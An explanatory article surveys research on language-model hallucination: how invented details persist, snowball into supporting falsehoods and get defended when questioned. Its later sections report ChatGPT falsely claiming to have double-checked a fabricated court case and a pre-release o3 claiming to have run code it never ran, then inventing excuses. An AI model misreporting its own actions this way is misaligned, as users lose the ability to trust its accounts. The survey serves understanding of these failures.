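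The models came out between August and December 2025. Without web search, their average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. The questions were deliberately hard and the judge was strict, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Fan and colleagues also tried changing the temperature in two models, which made almost no difference.

They also counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later turns. The counts cover only research questions, and none of these models had web search.

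| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated in later turns | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

In this setting, the models repeated 137 of 1,860 incorrect references, or about 7%, with rates for individual models ranging from about 4% to 20%. Models that made fewer errors did not necessarily repeat a smaller share of them. For example, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer incorrect references than GPT-5 but repeated a much larger share.

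A rate of 7% can look hard to reconcile with a copying probability of 0.994, but they measure different things. For a false detail to reappear unchanged, the model has to mention it again and also copy it correctly:

P(reappears unchanged) = P(mentioned again) × P(copied correctly | mentioned again).

If copying is nearly perfect, a reappearance rate of 7% means that later answers mentioned about 7% of the false references again. A follow-up question on another aspect of a topic often needs different sources. A scientific report, however, normally has a data statement, so a model that names a dataset in the methods section will very likely have to name it again. EXAMPLE-A should therefore return much more often than the references in HalluHard did, though that benchmark did not test single documents.

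The counts have other limits. An "incorrect" reference could be a real paper with the wrong year, so the 1,860 are not all invented papers. The counts also don't show whether the model copied a reference or would have produced it again without seeing its first answer. And because the judge examined at most five claims per answer, the researchers may have missed some repeats.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns of the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. The repeated references are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not run matching conversations with the first errors corrected. The rates might also have risen because later questions asked for more obscure details.

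In programming, the rate fell in later turns. The judge looked for code that installed, imported or called packages, functions or options that do not exist. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A narrower task leaves less room for inventions. The fall shows that a longer conversation does not always bring more errors, even though the earlier ones are still in the context.

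Web search greatly reduced false references but reduced false descriptions of real sources proportionally less. On the research questions, the share of claims with reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share with content errors, where the source did not support the claim, fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude.

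Search did not help everywhere. On legal questions, the overall hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. In the running example, a search might stop the model from citing a nonexistent dataset, but the model could still attach a real accession number to a description that does not fit the record.

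*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows unsupported claims through a conversation in more detail than earlier work. The researchers tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated medical consultations, turning 90 cases into 720 scenarios by withholding evidence, delaying it or adding a contradiction. After each turn, a judge model compared the claims in the reply with the clinical facts released so far. One measure, the "hallucination persistence ratio", tracks whether unsupported claims survive into later turns, and another covers those that become part of the evidence for the final diagnosis.

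Ding and colleagues found that these disruptions affected how false claims spread and whether models corrected themselves, but the evidence for the final diagnosis could still look sound. Checking only the final answer could therefore miss an unsupported claim that had influenced the conversation. Their scenarios resemble the running example more closely than HalluHard's follow-up questions do, because each turn concerns the same patient and earlier facts remain relevant.

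### When the detail changes

An invented number stays fixed only while the model can find it in the context and copy it accurately, which can be harder over long distances. Godey and Artzi tested whether models with 1.7 billion parameters could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in filler text. The texts ran from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the length used in training. A standard model retrieved the number in about half of the tests. A "sliding-window" model, whose attention heads reach back only 256 tokens, retrieved it in 14.3%.

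Adding a component that copies tokens directly from the context raised the sliding-window model's score to 99.4%, so the failures depend on the model's design as well as on length. These were small research models, and most of the tests used inputs longer than those they were trained on, so leading commercial models may behave differently. The experiment also does not show whether a model that fails to find an earlier number would write a new one or leave it out.

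Software that writes a long report by sending the model a separate request for each section can create the same problem over a short distance. If the request for the discussion includes the methods section, the model can copy EXAMPLE-A. If it includes only an outline that mentions "a public dataset of hospital admissions", the model has no number to copy. If the model then invents another six-digit number, the chance of a match is again one in a million under the earlier assumptions. An outline that contains EXAMPLE-A would keep the sections consistent, because the model could copy the number from there.

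The model might also give no number in a separate call. In a short-answer test of 350 questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when asked about fictitious papers and artworks than about obscure real ones. A model asked directly for the accession number of a fictitious dataset may therefore decline, while one asked for a complete data statement has more reason to invent a number.

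Summaries can also preserve the detail. When a conversation grows too long, some software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary includes EXAMPLE-A, later sections can copy it from there after the original passage is gone. If it includes only the statement that the analysis used a public dataset, the false claim survives without its number. Over many rounds of summarizing, the number is likely to be lost or altered. If each summary has a 90% chance of preserving it exactly, the chance that it survives five summaries in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Notes that software saves for later sessions can also carry a number forward.

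This suggests that some parts of the same invention will change faster than others. The model could again produce something close to "hospital admissions during heatwaves" from the topic alone, but not the same six digits. Lyn James's exchange with Gemini fits this pattern, although her challenge may have caused the number to change.

An invented detail can also change when one model's output becomes context for the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures whether false content weakens, grows, shifts in meaning or disappears along such a chain. A later model may copy the error exactly, but it may also correct it.

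A model can change a detail in response to new evidence, even when the original is still in view. The medical-imaging part of MedBench v5 measured how often a model wrongly kept an earlier diagnosis after later evidence had undermined it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at most 10% of the time in each of the eight test conditions. That part has only 15 cases, and a diagnosis is easier to reconsider than an arbitrary number because the symptoms and test results bear on it. In the running example, the equivalent would be a search result showing that the repository has no record under EXAMPLE-A.

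If the number does change, the context contains two versions. Suppose a separate call has put EXAMPLE-B in the discussion, and a final call then writes the data statement with the whole report in its context. An induction head now has two earlier patterns to continue, and the model may copy either number.

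## Why does the model invent further facts that support the detail?

A report that relies on a dataset has to describe it as well as name it. After writing EXAMPLE-A, the model must still give a sample size, the hosting platform and the deposit date. The context contains none of these, so the model invents them too. Researchers call this snowballing, where an early false statement leads the model to make further false statements that it would not otherwise have made.

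### False reasons for a false answer

The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models now several generations old. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime
- whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another, using a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities

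All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every question about senators and flights was no. A model that gave a wrong answer could therefore support it only with false claims about factors, senators or flights, which the researchers could check.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually answered before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 averaged 16.6% correct and GPT-3.5 averaged 39.87%, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

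When the researchers showed each model its own false claims in separate sessions, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A later version of the study (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%. A lack of knowledge therefore does not explain most of these claims.

Zhang and colleagues propose a two-part explanation. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and testing whether a number is prime takes many sequential steps, so a model that has to answer in its first token will often get it wrong. That token then stays in the context. In ordinary text, the words after "No" usually give reasons for "no", so a model that has wrongly answered "No" goes on to give reasons for that answer.

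The recognition rates may overstate how well the models spot false claims. Every claim in these checks was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without checking anything. GPT-4 may have had this tendency, since it wrongly answered "no" for more than half of the prime numbers.

### Do errors cause more errors?

A long text will usually contain more errors than a short one, even if no error leads to another. Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting H steps right in a row is pᴴ, so the length at which that chance falls to s is

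H = ln s / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Snowballing is a stronger claim because it means one mistake makes later ones more likely.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this happens in a simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

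To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length but not by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

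This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers changed only the errors in the history. But a wrong sum in one turn does not support a wrong sum in the next. Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to err in general, whereas GPT-4 produced a false multiplication that supported its specific false answer. Both effects could influence a report that cites EXAMPLE-A.

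### Does it help if the model reasons first?

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions, which made the models reason before answering. This eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 made its first false statement while reasoning, before it gave an answer. It listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned a route using the one it had invented.

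Many newer models have been trained to reason at length before they answer when their "thinking" mode is on. When Sinha and colleagues turned this mode on for the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not protect them from earlier errors, and telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. The researchers suggest two reasons why thinking mode helps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, may weaken the tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model treat each turn separately.

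Sinha and colleagues have since softened this claim. They originally wrote that recent thinking models "do not self-condition", but in their revised abstract of March 2026 they say only that thinking mitigates the effect. The body of the paper still has the stronger wording. The softer version fits the evidence better, because they tested thinking on only one family of models, and each turn of the task required only the previous total and one new number.

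In a harder test, reasoning models became less accurate after seeing wrong solutions, even when told to check them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems from eight sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each problem came with one or two wrong solutions, which the model had to check before writing its own. Accuracy typically fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

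| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The two commercial models lost far less than GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The comparison covers just 13 AIME and 21 HMMT problems, and the researchers tested the commercial models only on mathematics.

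Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their performance on most tasks. Some models, including GPT-OSS-20B, did poorly even after correctly judging the draft to be wrong, while the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes beat the scores they got without a draft. In the number puzzle, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models reused parts of the wrong draft's approach, so their new solutions were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it.

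Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On problems from the 2024 AIME, its score when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it achieved with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about reasoning may come from a difference in their tasks. In the running total, earlier mistakes are irrelevant to the next addition, so a model can ignore them. When a model is given a wrong draft of the same problem, it may build on the draft's method and intermediate results. A report on heatwave admissions is probably more like the second task, because its discussion has to build on the methods section's description of the data. Neither study tested invented citations, though.

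Reasoning can also start from a wrong commitment. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked one open-weight model a practical question 210 times with different instructions. The right answer was to drive, but the model chose to walk in 95% of the cases where it settled on an answer. Thinking made little difference. The model was wrong every time when the instructions required a set format with an early slot for the action. A data statement has a similar slot for the accession number, but results for one question and one model can't show how general the problem is.

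*TuringSpace* (2026) comes closer to studying how models invent supporting facts. It tests models on interactive visual puzzles like those that websites use to tell people from bots. In the failed attempts that the researchers analysed, open-weight reasoning models formed a wrong belief in their first steps, and more than four-fifths of their reasoning then built on it. The models also tended to invent evidence for the belief, especially when they had worked out a correct alternative or had reasoned for longer. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to label these patterns, so the results depend on the accuracy of its labels.

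### How one false claim affects the next

Long factual answers resemble a report more closely than puzzles do. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such answers from open models in the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with thinking turned off. Using web search, Claude split each answer into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported.

One measure is the relative risk, which compares how often a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one:

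relative risk = P(next unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next unsupported | this one supported).

On a hard topic, most claims may be wrong whether or not they influence one another. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti also calculated the relative risk using only answers that contained both kinds of claim. The table gives these results for LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long factual answers.

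| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference, in points | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with model size because the rate after supported claims falls. The difference in percentage points hardly changes from the 1.7B model upwards. Even after an unsupported claim, the 8B model has a lower rate than the 0.6B model has after a supported one.

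The comparison does not prove that one false claim causes the next. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure part of a topic, such as a minor politician's early career, and a model with little information about it may get several facts wrong independently. Restricting the sample to mixed answers does not rule out that explanation.

### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti opens by claiming that bigger language models are less reliable. The claim rests mainly on degradation, the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims between the start and the end of an answer. The table gives the published starting rates and degradation for LongFact++. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, are approximate because the starting rate and the rise come from different statistical fits.

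| Model | Rate at the start | Relative rise | Rate at the end | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The 32B model's rate more than doubles during an answer, which is a weakness, but it ends at about 28%, less than half the 0.6B model's starting rate. Each larger model in the table is more accurate than the previous one at both the start and the end. The larger models' relative rise looks steep partly because they start from a low rate. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model.

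The results on WildHallucinations, whose questions are about people and things that users have mentioned in real chatbot conversations, support the headline somewhat better. By the same calculation, the 32B model's rate rises from 45% to about 85%, while the 14B model's rises from 54% to about 70%. The sample had only 48 subjects, and on average the 32B model was still much more accurate than the 0.6B one.

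The error rate could also rise without snowballing. A model may give the best-known facts about a subject first and obscure ones later. A biography that begins with a birthplace and ends with minor awards would then become less accurate even if its early errors had no influence on later ones.

### Bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty

Chakrabarti's explanation of snowballing compares each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. (The name is generous, since the oracle is just another language model and can be wrong.) For a possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

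δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the probability the model gives to x and p_O is the probability the oracle gives it. Averaging over the tokens that the model might draw,

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which reflects how far the model and the oracle differ on average. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much that difference varies across possible tokens.

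Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. In natural logarithms, the disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61, which average 0.51. The squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21. The risk is larger because the model is equally likely to draw either token, even though the oracle gives one a much higher probability than the other.

The equation would hold for any quantity that varies, so the new information is in the measurements. From the 1.7B to the 14B Qwen3 model, risk's share of the squared error rose from 31% to 49%. Both risk and bias shrank in absolute terms, but bias shrank faster.

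When a model began its first unsupported claim, its entropy, its average disagreement with the oracle and its risk all jumped. Entropy then fell much faster than the other two. In all four models up to 8B parameters, the rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the rise in risk took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve.

A few tokens are only a few words, however. In the 8B model, entropy and risk both later settled about 10% above their levels before the claim. The figures show that entropy stops signalling a problem almost immediately, but not that risk stays high through the next paragraph.

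To test whether risk causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model. Whenever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, the software briefly replaced the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from the average, and ν keeps the average itself unchanged. In effect, this lowers the risk while leaving the bias where it was.

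Across six models from the three families, the best setting removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Increasing the risk did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, so the benefit did not come merely from disturbing the output. But the result for each of those models rests on about 20 answers, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the effect. The method also requires a stronger model at every step, and Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit on what such a control could achieve.

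A second version of the intervention changed only the text between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence because the original answers used for comparison were selected for having a false second claim. Regenerating that claim without any intervention would sometimes have produced a true one. The intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the 8B model's second false claims, but only about half of that model's claims after an unsupported claim are unsupported anyway.

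The study also measured semantic entropy, which is how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer. A detector that flags high semantic entropy would therefore tend to miss these later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

Chakrabarti interprets this as a failure that the model's own signals cannot reveal, but there may be a simpler reason. For each claim, the measure sorted 25 other answers to the original question by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of those answers mention the subject of an invented claim, they all fall into the last group and the semantic entropy is zero. The sample size of EXAMPLE-A could score zero simply because no other answer mentions EXAMPLE-A.

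All these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the results on relative risk come from models with at most 8 billion. Thinking was off throughout, and no human checked Claude's labels. The results may not apply to current commercial models, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much less swayed by wrong drafts than small open models were.

### How false claims spread through a research task

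Commercial research agents plan a task, search the web over many rounds and write a report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six of them on 100 tasks chosen because they provoke hallucinations. The researchers broke each agent's work into individual claims and actions, then checked the claims against the pages the agent had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in those pages.

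For three of the agents, the researchers also traced how errors might have spread. They linked two false claims if the earlier one implied the later one, and linked a false claim to a later action if the action relied on it. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer such errors early on and more errors towards the end.

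The 57% figure sounds like strong evidence of a cascade, but early errors have more text after them in which to find a match. If errors were spread evenly and someone picked pairs of them at random, the earlier one would fall in the first third

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%,

of the time. The timing therefore adds little to the case. The links themselves are more informative, although one claim can imply another without having caused it.

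In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions were based on the agent's own false claims. False claims may spread more easily through an agent's writing than through its choice of what to search for next, perhaps because each search brings in new text from outside. In a small test of 20 tasks, replacing the model inside Salesforce's agent with GPT-5 barely changed the share of late errors.

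Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in failures that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### The facts that gather round EXAMPLE-A

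Suppose the model then writes that EXAMPLE-A contains 50,000 hospital admissions, that a particular health-data platform hosts it and that researchers deposited it in March 2021. Each invention becomes part of the context for the next, so they tend to fit together. For instance, the opening letters of the accession number may suggest a platform, and the study period limits the plausible deposit dates. The model can also use invented figures to calculate others. If it writes that 4% of the admissions were for heatstroke, it can correctly add that there were 2,000 of them.

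In the prime-number experiment, GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor of 9677 because arithmetic can check it, but no calculation can show that 50,000 is the wrong size for a dataset that does not exist. In a fresh context, a model could at most reply that it has no record of EXAMPLE-A. The sample size still counts as snowballing, because the model would have had no reason to state one without the invented dataset.

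None of these experiments counted the false facts that models add about an invented accession number, and the rates for ordinary long answers may be too low for this case. A biography of a real person can return to true statements after one wrong date, but any specific statement about the contents of EXAMPLE-A is false. If the researcher later replaces EXAMPLE-A with the number of a real dataset, the sample size, platform and deposit date will stay in the report, even though they probably don't describe that dataset.

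## Why does the model defend the detail when it is questioned?

When the researcher asks about EXAMPLE-A, the model replies that the number is right and that anyone can download the dataset. A New York lawyer got a very similar answer in 2023 after asking ChatGPT about a court decision it had invented.

### Invented cases in a New York court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions to support the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the judge, Castel (2023), reports that Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and its answer cited no cases. He then typed requests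 such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced decisions that do not exist.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court ordered Mata's lawyers to supply a copy, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for one. It generated an excerpt that named three real judges and quoted other decisions, several of them also invented. Its docket number and citation belonged to other cases. The story was also inconsistent. It opened with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turned to Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

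Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, in an exchange quoted in Slashdot's *Lawyer 'Greatly Regrets' Relying on ChatGPT*. ChatGPT said yes and repeated the full citation. When Schwartz asked for its source, it apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It also said the other cases were real. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, neither database has the case, so ChatGPT's claim to have checked was false, as was the citation.

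These assurances may not have misled anyone. Schwartz's first affidavit implied that he had asked the questions before relying on the cases. His later declaration said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was false. Castel found that the shifting explanations undermined Schwartz's credibility. Schwartz had also looked for the full decision himself, failed to find it, and not disclosed this. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. The screenshots reliably record how a 2023 model answered such questions, but they are weak evidence that its answers caused the filing.

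### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The version Transluce tested had no tools, so it could not run code. Human testers and automated agents held more than 1,000 conversations with o3 and other models, and the team used software to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. The team also counted 352 instances in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

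In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then questioned the result. o3 described a test in Python, a programming language, and printed the test's output and timings. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a typing mistake. Later it claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and that the original was gone because it had already closed the program.

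ChatGPT had defended the invented case itself. By contrast, o3 conceded that its number was wrong, which anyone could check by division, but defended an account of how it had obtained the number that nobody could verify. A model questioned about EXAMPLE-A could similarly admit that the digits are wrong, blame a copying error, and still maintain that the dataset exists.

The counts do not give a rate for ordinary use, because the testers were looking for this behaviour. Transluce also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT-series models did. The team offered several hypotheses:

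- Training that rewards correct final answers may encourage guessing when the model cannot solve a problem.
- Pretending to run code may help the model work out some answers, so training could reinforce the habit.
- The software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context before each new turn. A user who asks how o3 found a number is asking about text that o3 can no longer read.

Removing earlier reasoning may also have helped the Qwen3 models ignore their previous mistakes in the running-total experiment, although it leaves a model with no record of how it made them.

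### Five explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model stands by a false claim, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model continues the text coherently | It supports a claim when support is the likeliest next step in the conversation, and withdraws it when a retraction is likelier |
| The model favours answers it can see it gave | It changes an answer less often when the answer is visible and marked as its own |
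| The model has no record of how the detail arose | Its account of the origin varies when regenerated, and becomes more accurate if earlier reasoning stays in the context |
| Training rewards seeming competent | Defence becomes more common after such training, and less common after training that rewards admitting limits |
| The model is deceiving the user | It contains information that the claim is false, and its answers depend on what the user can find out |

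These explanations can overlap. For example, training could strengthen a model's preference for its own answers. The coherence explanation is the hardest to test because it can fit almost any result. When Schwartz asked his question, the conversation already contained a case name, a court, a citation and quotations, and "yes" fits that text well. But conversations also contain apologies and corrections, so a retraction would have fitted too. The explanation is useful only if it can be used to predict which of the two a given question will produce.

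Transluce's comparison between model series also leaves the cause unclear. The o-series models differed from the GPT series both in their training and in having their reasoning removed from the context, so either difference could explain the higher rate. An experiment could separate the two explanations by leaving the reasoning in the context and asking the same questions.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

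Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model, told it that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half the conditions. In the others, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

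The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Condition | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice that contradicted the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with all the data in the context | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When the advice contained no answer and the model could see its own answer, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information.

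In the last row, the model could see the same kind of answer, but the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a drive for self-consistency. A simpler explanation is also possible, because people contradict others far more often than themselves in ordinary writing, and a model that had learned this pattern would behave the same way without such a drive.

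Copying alone cannot explain the result. In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly. When the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was right. So the model did process the question again, but it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. With EXAMPLE-A, processing the question again would help much less, because the model has no information about which number is right.

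Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it. This shortcut is often reasonable, since a model usually has some basis for its answer. In the running example, the model had no basis for the number it printed, and nothing in the number shows this.

Newer models may be less prone to this effect. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale between two options. They recorded each model's usual answer, then presented the dilemma again with a different position planted in the prompt, attributed either to the model ("your previous answer") or to "some people". They counted how often the model came to prefer the planted position to its usual one.

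With the "previous answer" wording, GPT-4o did so in 90% of trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 80% and the small Qwen-2.5 in 100%. With the "some people" wording, the rates were 29%, 36% and 47%. Among the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer, the "previous answer" rate ranged from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. The word "your" mattered more than the instruction to take note of the answer. For GPT-4o, removing "your" cut the rate from 80.6% to 13.3%.

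The models then received an argument for their original position. GPT-5.4 kept the planted position in 27% of the trials in which it had adopted it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47%. These rates did not depend on whether the prompt had called the position the model's own. That label seems to help a model adopt a position, but it does not explain why the model keeps it. The positions concerned moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer, so these percentages may not apply to facts such as accession numbers.

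### How a model explains text it has already written

A model with no record of how it produced a detail can still write an explanation that suits a question about the detail's origin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example when they studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

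ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese* and o3's story about a clipboard glitch may have arisen in the same way. In both cases, a person asked about a process, and the model described what a careful assistant or programmer might have done. This would also explain why the stories are so ordinary, since people often do lose things through copying errors.

However, a model's answers about its own output may partly reflect what happened inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted words into Claude's responses. In one example, the prompt asked what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, and Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that the word was an accident.

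Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but this time added a pattern that represents "bread" to Claude's internal activity before the inserted answer. Claude now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. The visible conversation was the same both times, so Claude's response must have depended partly on whether its earlier internal state matched the word.

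It is uncertain what this predicts for EXAMPLE-A. The model produced the number itself, so its internal state before the number presumably favoured an accession number. But if it gave every digit the same probability, little in that state pointed to these particular digits. The model might accept that it intended to cite a dataset but be much less reliable about whether it intended this number. Accepting a word as intended also doesn't confirm that it is true. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In another of the experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

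### Does the model believe what it defends?

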